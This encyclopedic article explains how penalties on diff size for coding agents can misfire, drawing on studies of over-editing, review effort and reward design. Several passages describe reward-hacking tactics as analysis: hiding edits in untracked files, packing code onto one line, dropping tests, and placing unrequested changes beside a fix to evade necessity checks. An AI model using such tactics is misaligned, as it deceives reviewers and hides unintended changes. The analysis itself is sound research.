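# How Penalties on Diff Size Go Wrong in Coding Agents

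## Diff size, and why coding agents are asked to keep it small

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (a software project's files and their history) through tools such as a file editor and a command line. Examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user code to paste in, an agent plans the work, changes the files, runs the tests and tries again with little human help (*On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 2025).

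When the agent stops, version-control software compares the tracked files before and after its work and lists the lines removed and added. This list is called the diff, or patch. Diff size can be measured in lines, characters, tokens (the words and symbols of the code), nodes of the syntax tree (the program's grammatical structure), blocks or files. On sites such as GitHub, whoever wrote the diff submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers read it and decide whether to merge it.

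Coding agents often change more code than a task needs. To limit this, developers write a minimal-diff instruction into the prompt, telling the agent to change as little as possible. Researchers who train models sometimes add a size penalty to the reward, the score the model is trained to maximize, so that larger edits lower the score. Both methods use small diff size as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want, and an agent can improve a proxy while getting further from what people want.

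### Grading by tests

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly grade with tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a widely used one, as 2,294 GitHub issues with hidden tests that score each fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 Python tasks. Each task has some tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others that already pass and should keep passing. A patch that passes all of them counts as resolving the task. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 18 recent models on this benchmark, which resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of tasks.

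The grade doesn't depend on the size of the patch, so a one-line fix and a fifty-line rewrite get the same grade if both pass.

### A one-line bug and a sixty-line patch

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error, a boundary that is wrong by one step. Correcting one line makes all five of the function's tests pass. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validates the input, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve, and it passes the same five tests. This is an example of over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires while still passing the tests.

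The researchers gave the same input to 20 frontier models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch ranged from 2 inserted lines to 60, and the newest releases did not always write smaller patches than the models they replaced. The extra length seems to come from the model rather than the task. Training that rewarded only correctness did not remove it; when Zhu and colleagues trained a small model this way, its repairs worked but were bulky.

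Five tests are weak evidence that sixty lines are unnecessary, since a check for missing values may well be worth having. The wider benchmark has a better foundation. Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and used a script to alter each solution's syntax tree in one or two places. The script drew on a fixed list of faults: `<` becomes `<=`, `range(n)` becomes `range(n+1)`, a sort is reversed, a slice starts one element late. The researchers kept a damaged function only if it failed its original tests. In the final set, 232 tasks have one fault and 168 have two.

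A script inserts each fault, so the smallest known repair is to reverse it, and that reversal serves as the reference patch for judging a model's work. Of these repairs, 50.2% need a single token edit, 91.8% need at most two, and none touches more than two lines. The functions average 10.4 executable lines, and the longest has 34. Zhu and colleagues preferred scripted faults to bugs written by a language model because a script controls how local the fault is, so they can measure anything a model changes beyond the reversal as excess.

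This design makes the benchmark less realistic. Fixing one wrong operator in a ten-line function is very different from fixing a bug that spans several files of a real project. The benchmark also excludes refactoring and new features by design, though a broad rewrite may be what the developer wants in those cases. The results are good evidence that models over-edit when the correct change is very small, but they provide little evidence about how often the correct change is that small.

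Outside controlled experiments, the absolute size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is too large, because that depends on what the task needed. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests on GitHub tend to be smaller and more local than people's, perhaps because people take on the bigger jobs. But when Goel and colleagues held the task fixed, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, though most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

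### The case for small patches

Zhu and colleagues argue for minimal patches in maintenance work, where the code already exists and mostly works. A small patch gives reviewers less to read and keeps clutter out of the project's history. It preserves undocumented design choices in the old code. It is also less likely to cause regressions by breaking working behaviour that no test covers.

Research on human developers gives some support for keeping diffs small. Goel and colleagues cite studies from 2005 and 2013 in which the size of a change predicted defects, and one from 2018 in which larger changes took longer to review. These are correlations, and large changes also tend to be difficult, so shrinking the diff of a given change may not reduce its risk in proportion.

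Evidence from agents' own pull requests is mixed on whether size affects merging. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers about 33,000 pull requests from five agents and finds that the unmerged ones tend to be larger, touch more files and often fail the project's automated checks. A manual review of 600 pull requests in the same study also found reasons that have little to do with size, such as duplicates, unwanted features and reviewers who never engaged. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers 31,268 closed agent pull requests and finds no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories changed. Each additional commit (a separately saved step) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. The regression did not include the number of lines, so it does not show whether length itself puts maintainers off.

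METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took a more direct approach in a study published in March. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches on GitHub as they normally would. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. To check the maintainers' consistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests.

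The study gives no figure for patch size, so it cannot show that maintainers rejected that half because the patches were bloated. Maintainers who rejected a patch gave one main reason from a short list: the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it touched unrelated code and broke it, or the code quality was poor. METR mentions verbose code under code quality, along with departures from the project's standards, and does not count it separately. It also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so maintainers never saw that source of bulk. The Decoder's news report *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections came from functional errors and not from style.

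The METR study is also limited because its models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, well behind the current ones, and each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise after comments. The study does establish that passing the tests is much easier than satisfying a maintainer, but it is unknown how much of that gap a smaller diff would close.

### Two goals behind one limit

METR's list of reasons separates two complaints that "this patch is too big" runs together. Verbose code wastes the time of the person who reads it. Code that breaks something unrelated harms whoever depends on the software, however quick it was to read. A size limit may therefore serve either of two goals:

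- **Less work for reviewers.** This depends on what the diff contains and how hard it is to understand.
- **Less unintended change.** This depends on the agent's footprint, everything it changed inside or outside the diff, including installed packages, databases and running services.

A change can easily meet one of the goals without meeting another. Renaming a function across forty files makes a long, dull diff but may leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Added tests give the reviewer more to read but make regressions less likely. In many tasks in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, altering one token is enough to make a working function fail, and no plausible size limit would stop an edit that small.

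In one of their examples, an unintended change got past the tests. GPT-5.5 had to repair two small faults in a function that logs processor use. It fixed them, but it also collected the measurements and wrote them as a single JSON array (one structured block of data) instead of one record per line. Any other program that reads the log line by line would presumably stop working. That patch was large, but a short edit to the output format could do the same damage.

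Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs that went far beyond the known fix and found that 34.7% changed outputs, side effects or input data. This figure is rough because GPT-5.5 did the labelling, and five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

In small repairs, the two goals seem to coincide. Zhu and colleagues had three developers with five to ten years' experience compare 100 pairs of passing repairs and judge separately which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. When a majority of the developers agreed, they favoured the patch with the smaller excess over the known fix in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Size is therefore an excellent proxy for both judgments in a ten-line function. But faithfulness to the original code is only part of avoiding unintended change,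 and the developers were comparing single functions with no surrounding project that side effects could reach.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

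Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G*(*s*), where *s* is a state of the world, but can act only on a proxy *M*(*s*). The regulator accepts every state in which *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. For coding agents, the regulator is the developer or the trainer, and *s* is the state after the agent's work. *G* is a working fix together with one or both of the goals above. *M* is negative diff size, so the threshold becomes a cap on size. Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss code, so the applications to diffs that follow are inferences from their definitions, and no experiment supports them.

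**Regressional** Goodhart needs only an imperfect proxy. If the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise, then selecting for a high *M* selects partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A developer who always keeps the shortest of ten passing patches will sometimes keep one that is short because it is cryptic, which saves the reviewer no effort. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

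**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. If a bug needs only a one-line fix, cutting a sixty-line patch down to that line removes clutter. Cutting the last line as well produces the smallest possible diff, an empty one, but removes the fix, and the first fifty-nine cuts give no sign that this will happen. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply.

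**Causal** Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so pushing on the proxy does not improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a language model's answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. With diffs, the proxy is shortness. A developer who understands a bug tends to write a fix that is both short and correct, but a line limit forces the fix to be short without helping anyone understand the bug.

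**Adversarial** Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The version closest to a size penalty is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after the incentive as its earlier goal plus the regulator's metric, *G*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>R</sub>. A reward for passing tests minus a charge for diff size has the same form. An agent under that reward can gain by putting three statements on one line, or by making its change in a file that version control does not track. It can do this without any hostility towards the developer, because its reward depends on the measured diff size. Using the untracked file gives reviewers less to read, but it also lets through a change that nobody sees.

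*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with long tails (rare but very large gaps) making harm more likely. Diff size looks like a candidate for the strong version, because most lines that an agent trims from a bloated patch matter little, but occasionally it removes a check that kept bad data out.

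## What patch size does and does not measure

A limit on diff size can help only to the extent that smaller diffs mean less work for reviewers and less unintended change. Researchers have measured both relationships, but in patches from off-the-shelf models and agents, not from agents trained against a size penalty. Because a proxy tends to become less reliable once it is optimised, these figures may overstate how well diff size tracks either goal in agents trained to reduce it.

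### Size and review effort

The strongest evidence in favour of size is the comparison in which a majority of three developers nearly always preferred the patch with the smaller excess over the known fix. Zhu and colleagues calculate that excess by stripping comments and formatting, splitting each function into tokens, and counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into another. This count is the Levenshtein distance. They divide it by the token count of the longer version to get a normalised distance *d*. If *C* is the damaged function, *G* the function after the reference patch and *M* the function after the model's patch, the excess is

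*E*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

The reference patches average a distance of only 0.017, so when *E* is large, almost all of it comes from changes the model made beyond the reversal.

The researchers hid the models' names and the scores from the developers, and balanced which patch came first. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 between the patch with the smaller excess and the majority's choice on ease of review, and 0.94 on faithfulness to the original. The developers were unanimous on 77 of the 100 pairs for ease of review and on 89 for faithfulness.

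Added cognitive complexity did worse than plain length, even though it measures difficulty more directly. It counts the extra branches and nesting in a repair, which should make code harder to follow, but it matched the majority in only 72.7% of cases on ease of review and 69.2% on faithfulness. Plain length therefore seems to be the better guide for small repairs, although the sample is small and the three developers were volunteers whom the authors knew personally.

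A high excess can also mean that the model found a different but equally good fix. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on four. Unnecessary edits therefore accounted for 82.3% of the 96 clear cases (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). A penalty based on distance from the reference patch would thus mostly penalize real over-editing, but in roughly one case in six it would penalize a valid alternative fix.

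Some measures of patch size agree more closely than others. Over 1,123 correct repairs by models that Zhu and colleagues had trained, token distance correlated at about 0.91 with both a line count and a comparison of syntax trees. It sometimes ranked patches differently from CodeBLEU, a similarity score based partly on shared runs of tokens. In two cases, o4-mini fixed the bug and renamed nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. o4-mini's patch was smaller by token distance, but GPT-4.1's scored better on CodeBLEU, because renaming a variable breaks up many shared runs, while rewriting a statement can leave the runs around it intact.

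The points above concern two patches for the same bug. Reviewers on GitHub get patches for different tasks, where size is less closely linked to review effort. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. It measured effort as the number of reviews and comments on each pull request, which correlated with size at about 0.6.

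They then tried to predict which fifth of pull requests took the most effort to review. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-effort pull request ranks above a randomly chosen lower-effort one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Size alone scored 0.93 when the test data came from a later period, but only 0.65 on repositories and agents absent from the training data. A model that also used file types, the description and other features available at submission scored 0.83 on those unseen repositories and agents. Much of size's apparent predictive power seems to come from differences between projects and agents rather than from the burden of reading longer patches.

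Dao and colleagues' figures suggest one such difference. Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests in the data, and 42.9% of those merged within a minute of opening, compared with less than 3% for the other agents. Nobody reviews much code in a minute, so a low comment count may mean that nobody looked. The instant merges were also smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines against 104 for the rest, which would strengthen the correlation between size and comments for reasons unrelated to how hard the code was to review. Among small pull requests that did get attention, the researchers found some that looked safe but stalled because the agent could not handle a reviewer's subjective feedback.

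Other studies give size a smaller role. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) gave their models each pull request's lines added and deleted, file count, description text and repository details at submission. These features predicted acceptance well but explained comment counts and time to merge only modestly. Pansuriya and colleagues suspect that reviewers' availability and each project's habits account for much of the rest. They also note that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one can raise a hard design question.

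*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reviews earlier research on human developers, which is similarly mixed. Studies of GitHub projects found that shorter pull requests get reviewed faster. In the Linux kernel, patch size was linked to review time but not to the time before a patch was integrated.

These results are consistent with patch size being a good measure of review effort among patches for the same task, and a mediocre one across tasks. A size penalty in training compares attempts at the same task, where size is the better measure. A fixed cap, such as a 200-line limit on pull requests, applies the same threshold to different tasks, where size is less reliable.

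### Size and unintended change

In small repairs, the risk of unintended change rises with size at first and then levels off. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 8,195 passing repairs by the kinds of extra change they contained. Two of the categories behave very differently as the excess grows:

| Excess edit distance | Repairs | Rewrote the data flow | Changed outputs, side effects or input data |
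|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 2.4% | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 11.4% | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 66.8% | 36.4% |

Rewriting the data flow (solving the task again instead of patching it) correlates closely with patch size, because a rewrite takes many tokens. Changes to outputs, side effects or input data can take few. They are common even in repairs slightly larger than the reference patch, and not much more common in repairs with several times the excess. Only about one in eight of the repairs with such a change had an excess of 0.5 or more. Shrinking a very large repair to a medium-sized one would therefore give the reviewer less to read but might do little to prevent altered behaviour. The labels for these changes are the least reliable in the set, so the exact percentages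 are less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

In a full repository there is usually no known minimal fix to compare with. Goel and colleagues therefore ask of each part of a patch whether the task's tests still pass without it. They call the method Delta Residue Attribution. It works on the agent's trajectory, the record of every action the agent took and every result it saw:

1. **Replay the trajectory.** Starting from the original files, the method repeats the agent's edits in order and notes which step last wrote each line. It discards any trajectory whose replay does not reproduce the submitted patch exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of trajectories pass this check.
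2. **Split the patch into blocks.** A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Runs separated by at most one unchanged line count as a single block, and so does a whole new or deleted file. The method sorts blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
3. **Revert each block.** The method restores one block to its original lines and leaves the rest of the patch in place.
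4. **Rerun the task's tests.** If a test now fails, the block is needed. If they all still pass, it is unneeded.

A patch's *necessity precision* is the share of its blocks that are needed. For a patch with blocks *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>k</sub>,

NP = (*n*(*u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *n*(*u*<sub>k</sub>)) / *k*,

where *n*(*u*) is 1 if reverting block *u* makes the tests fail and 0 otherwise.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function `parse_date` that crashes on an empty string when it should return `None`. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a line that writes to a debugging log. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so the necessity precision is 1/4. A score of 1 means that no single block can be removed without making the test fail, though two or more might still be removable together.

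The researchers applied the method to 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models, all run through GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. Of these trajectories, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They graded the developers' own patches the same way.

The median size ratio of 2.33 on SWE-bench Verified makes the agents' patches look oversized because it compares everything the agent wrote, including tests, with the developer's source patch alone. The ratio falls to 1.09 when test files are excluded, and to 0.86 when only code blocks are counted. Of the agents' extra edits (all test edits, plus any other blocks not needed to pass the tests), 61% are tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting.

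Agents score slightly higher than developers on necessity, with a mean of 0.887 on code blocks against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models leave significantly less unneeded code than developers do, four show no significant difference, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash line, leave more. On DeepSWE, agents score 0.797 and developers 0.785. Most of the extra edits there (58%) are code, so the explanation that the extra edits are mostly tests does not hold for larger jobs.

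Agents produced 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified while writing the fix. They produced only 154 while exploring or reproducing the bug, so most of the unneeded code is not left over from debugging.

To compare block size with necessity directly, Goel and colleagues used location as a separate sign that a block is superfluous. They checked whether each block lay outside every function that the developer's patch touched, which was true of 2,607 of the 14,591 code blocks. The unneeded flag predicted these blocks with an AUC of 0.718. Block size scored 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. Deleting a patch's largest blocks would therefore be no more likely to remove these blocks than deleting blocks at random.

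The flag caught 62% of the stray blocks, and only 43% of the blocks it flagged were stray. Location is also only a rough stand-in for what a reviewer would remove, since an agent may correctly fix a bug in a different function from the one the developer chose. Goel and colleagues hypothesize that necessity tracks human judgment better than edit distance does, but they treat this as unconfirmed because they have not collected the human judgments of 80 blocks that they planned.

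Patch size works better for comparing whole models, provided that only code is counted. The four models that change the most code relative to developers, the three Gemini Flash models and Claude Haiku 4.5, also have the four lowest necessity scores. Size is less useful for distinguishing among the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write almost the same amount of code per developer line (0.86 and 0.84), but their necessity scores are 0.922 and 0.887. Code size may be adequate for identifying a habitually verbose model, but it barely helps in deciding which block to remove from a particular patch.

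### How far necessity depends on the tests

Reverting a block shows only whether the chosen tests notice its absence. Developers' patches make the problem plain, because the tests on SWE-bench Verified pass without 33% of the code blocks that developers wrote. Few people would conclude that a third of those developers' work was pointless. (The developers' mean score is nevertheless 0.864 because it averages over patches, and half of their patches have a single code block, which scores 1 automatically.)

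On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger patches, Goel and colleagues found that developers score only about 0.5, while the two models they ran score about 0.6. About half of the reference patch is unnecessary for passing the tests, so it is a poor standard for how small a patch should be.

The researchers therefore built a stronger check. For each code block that the tests did not need, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran these scripts on three versions of the project: with the agent's full patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developer's patch. Of 3,559 such blocks from agents, 89% changed the program's behaviour in at least one script. For 35.5% of all the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests that the block did something right that the tests had missed. For 44.6%,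 the developer's version behaved as though the block were absent, so the agent had made a change that the developer had not.

The stronger check counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it or if it makes the same change in behaviour as the developer's patch. Under this check, agents' mean score rises to 0.925 and developers' to 0.970, so the agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. Twelve models score significantly below the developers, and none scores significantly above them.

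The reversal is weaker evidence against agents than it looks, because any effect a developer's own block has on behaviour matches the developer's patch by definition. Of the 432 developer blocks checked, 363 changed behaviour, and all 363 were counted as needed. An agent's block counts as needed only if its effect matches the developer's choices. Goel and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which any change in behaviour makes a block needed, and the agents again did better than the developers, by 0.8 points. Whether agents write more unneeded code than people therefore depends on whether "needed" means that the tests require the block, that the developer wanted its effect, or only that it changes behaviour. For avoiding unintended change, the 44.6% is probably the more useful number, because it covers blocks that do something the developer's patch does not.

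Reverting blocks one at a time to see which are needed also misclassifies some code. Suppose an agent adds a helper function that the task doesn't require, and a line that calls it. Removing only the function crashes the program, so the function counts as needed. An unneeded line next to the fix also counts as needed, because it is in the same block. Where the tests miss behavior that the task requires, needed code counts as unneeded, so pruning finished patches this way also removes code that the task requires.

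### How a weak proxy selects for its error

For whole patches, Goel and colleagues report how several measures correlate with the share of an agent's code that lies outside the functions the developer touched. The rank correlation is 0.21 for edit distance, 0.25 for lines relative to the developer's patch and 0.40 for the share of unneeded lines. All are positive, but pushing down a measure with a correlation of about 0.2 may help only slightly and have drawbacks, as the following invented example shows.

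Suppose that every passing patch contains the same ten-line fix. Half of the patches also contain ten lines of unneeded code. Independently of that, a patch has 0, 20, 40 or 60 lines of tests, all equally common. There are then eight kinds of patch, and total length correlates with unneeded code at 0.22. A developer who wants less unneeded code takes two patches of different kinds and keeps the shorter:

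| Average lines | Any patch | Shorter of two |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | 10 | 10 |
| Unneeded code | 5 | 4.3 |
| Tests | 30 | 15.7 |
| Total | 45 | 30 |

Patch size falls by a third, but 14.3 of the 15 lines saved are tests. The number of test lines varies far more than the amount of unneeded code, so a short patch is usually short because it has few tests. A stricter cutoff does not necessarily help. If the developer keeps only the shortest quarter of patches, half of them still contain unneeded code, the same share as before, and none has tests.

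The same arithmetic applies to any total whose parts vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve. Selecting for a low total shrinks each part in proportion to its variance, so the wanted part's share of the reduction is the square of its correlation with the total. That share is about 5% in the example (0.22²), about 6% at a correlation of 0.25, and only 16% at 0.40. The rest of the reduction comes from the other parts, which are the proxy's error. Real patches will not follow the formula exactly, and Goel and colleagues' figures are rank correlations with an imperfect stand-in for unneeded code, so these percentages give a rough scale rather than predictions.

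The tests that agents add make a patch longer, but they are useful work. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A developer who selects for short patches would lose some of that protection.

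Penalizing patch size in training could make the loss larger than selecting finished patches by size does. A developer can only choose among the patches already written, while an agent in training can learn to write whatever kind scores best. SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so an agent's own tests do not affect whether its patch passes. If a reward graded this way also penalized every changed line, leaving out those tests would be the easiest way to reduce the penalty. This is an inference from the incentive, since Goel and colleagues did not train any agents.

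Leaving test files out of the count would remove this incentive. Size would still be a poor measure of unneeded code, because the AUROC of 0.478 already covers only code blocks. Penalizing unneeded blocks instead of lines would be a closer proxy, but an agent could learn to exploit its gaps. For instance, it could write an unrequested change directly beside the fix, so that the two form one block and the tests fail when that block is removed.

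## Edit-size penalties in training rewards

A trainer who wants smaller diffs has to decide how many points to deduct for each changed line relative to the reward for a working fix. Four reward designs published in 2026 balance the two differently. The models in these studies write each repair in a single response, without using tools to explore a repository, so the results are direct evidence about training models to edit less but not about full coding agents. The reward calculations below apply the published formulas to invented patches, and no experiment tested them.

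### How a score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Three of the four designs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of repairs for the same bug, usually 8 or 16, and each repair gets a reward *R*. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages:

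*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes repairs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter. Adding a point to every repair's reward changes nothing, and if all eight repairs get the same reward, the bug gives the model no reason to prefer one over another.

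Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, first trained a model to repair Python and Verilog (a hardware description language) code, rewarding only correctness. They measured edit cost, the number of lines inserted, deleted or substituted divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. During training, the pass rate rose, but the edit cost also rose past 0.6, the equivalent of changing six lines in a ten-line program.

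### Four formulas

**A capped charge for size.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, score a patch *y* as

*w*<sub>apply</sub> *r*<sub>apply</sub> + *w*<sub>test</sub> *r*<sub>test</sub> − *γ* min(*η*|Δ(*y*)|, *r*<sub>max</sub>).

Here *r*<sub>apply</sub> is 1 if the patch applies cleanly and 0 otherwise, *r*<sub>test</sub> is the share of tests that pass, and |Δ(*y*)| is the size of the edit. The penalty grows with edit size until it reaches the cap.

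A separate reward model learns to predict this score, and the repair model trains on the predictions rather than the score itself. It uses PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate instead of a group average. The reward model's input is only the patch, without the bug report or the surrounding code. Li and colleagues found that this worked better than including the full context (40.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, against 38.9%), perhaps because context lets the reward model give high scores to easy bugs instead of good patches. But without that context, the reward model cannot determine how much code a fix requires, so it has little basis for penalizing a necessary 80-line patch less than a bloated one.

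**A charge relative to the reference patch.** Zhu and colleagues charge for the excess distance *E*(*M*), the amount by which a repair exceeds the reference patch. The reward is

*R*(*M*) = 0.1 − *E*(*M*) if the repair passes, and −0.2 if it fails or does not parse.

The formula depends on the reference patch's size but not its content, so a different fix of the same size earns the same reward. This seems sensible because Li and colleagues found that 41% of their model's correct fixes shared less than half their tokens with the reference patch. They also got a lower resolve rate from rewarding similarity to the reference than from rewarding test results.

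**A charge on correct repairs only.** Ke and colleagues charge for size only if enough of the group passes. If *D*<sub>i</sub> is the edit cost of a correct repair, its penalty is

*P*<sub>i</sub> = *σ*((*D*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*D*)) / std(*D*)),

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs in the group, and *σ* is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An incorrect repair earns 0. A correct one earns 1 − *βP*<sub>i</sub> when the share of correct repairs in the group is at least a threshold *α*, and 1 when it is below. The main experiments use *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.05. With eight repairs per group, the penalty therefore applies only when at least seven pass.

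**Similarity multiplied by success.** Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, measure the size of an edit as *D* = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). With *D*<sub>m</sub> for the model's edit and *D*<sub>h</sub> for the developer's, the reward is

*R* = (0.2*b* + 0.4*p*<sub>pre</sub> + 0.4*p*<sub>post</sub>) / (1 + 0.33 *D*<sub>m</sub>/*D*<sub>h</sub>).

Here *b* is 1 if the code builds, *p*<sub>pre</sub> is the pass rate on tests that the old function passed, and *p*<sub>post</sub> is the pass rate on tests that it failed. Multiplication makes a small edit worthless if the code does not build, since no tests can then pass.

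### A small gamble against a larger, safer fix

Suppose passing earns 1 point and each changed line costs 0.005 points, with no cap. A model can write a 3-line patch with a 50% chance of passing or an 80-line patch with an 80% chance. The expected scores are

- 3 lines: 0.5 − 3 × 0.005 = 0.485
- 80 lines: 0.8 − 80 × 0.005 = 0.40

The small patch scores higher, although it fails far more often. Penalizing only patches that pass narrows the gap, because a failed 80-line attempt no longer loses points for its length. The small patch still scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.985 = 0.4925 against 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The penalty at which the two patches score equally rises only from about 0.0039 points per line to 0.0048.

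Capping the penalty, as Li and colleagues do, can reverse the result. If the penalty cannot exceed 0.1 points, the 80-line patch scores 0.70 and the small one still scores 0.485. But lines after the twentieth then add nothing to the penalty, so it doesn't discourage a model from writing 80 lines when it needs only 20.

The reward from Ke and colleagues deducts at most *β* from a correct repair. With *β* = 0.05, the larger patch therefore earns at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average, while the small one earns at most 0.5. Even with *β* = 0.25, the strongest penalty they tried, the larger patch would earn at least 0.60.

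Under the relative penalty used by Zhu and colleagues, a failed repair earns −0.2 and a passing one earns 0.1 − *E*(*M*), where *E*(*M*) is its excess. A passing repair therefore earns less than a failed one when its excess is above 0.3. In their tests of frontier models, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an average excess of 0.44 over its passing repairs when the prompt did not ask it to preserve the code. A passing repair with that excess would earn −0.34, so training would favour a failed repair over it.

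A passing repair smaller than the reference patch has a negative excess and earns more than 0.1. Subtracting the reference patch's size doesn't change which of two passing repairs scores higher, because both have the same amount subtracted. It only increases the reward for passing relative to failing when the reference patch is large. A very small patch with a 50% chance of passing has a higher expected reward than a patch of the reference size with an 80% chance once the reference distance exceeds about 0.18, meaning that the reference patch changes roughly a fifth of the tokens.

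The bonus for being smaller than the reference could also reward an incomplete repair. Zhu and colleagues put between one and ten faults in each training program and kept the program if it failed its tests, which does not guarantee that the tests catch every fault. A repair that leaves an undetected fault in place would pass, be smaller than the reference patch and earn more than the complete repair. Passing repairs smaller than the reference made up 8.5% of the correct repairs that the trained models produced for fault types absent from training. Some of these may be complete fixes that are just shorter, as the figure does not separate them from incomplete ones.

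### Empty patches and partial fixes

Partial credit creates a different problem. In an invented task with ten tests, eight already pass and two need new behaviour. The developer's change covers 80 lines. A model can change nothing, write three lines that make one of the two failing tests pass, or write a full fix as long as the developer's. The code builds in every case.

Li and colleagues define their coefficients as symbols, so the table uses assumed values: 0.2 points for a patch that applies, up to 0.8 for tests, and a penalty of 0.005 per line, capped at 0.1. For Zhong and colleagues, the table uses their own coefficients and an assumed 30 characters per line.

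| Reward | No change | 3-line partial fix | 80-line full fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −0.5 or less | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| Zhu and colleagues | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ke and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The two rewards that give no credit until every test passes clearly favour the full fix, while the two with partial credit slightly favour the partial fix. In the capped design, making the last test pass adds 0.08 points, but the extra lines subtract 0.085. With a slightly lower cap, the full fix would score higher, so this row shows what can happen with plausible weights, not what happened in training.

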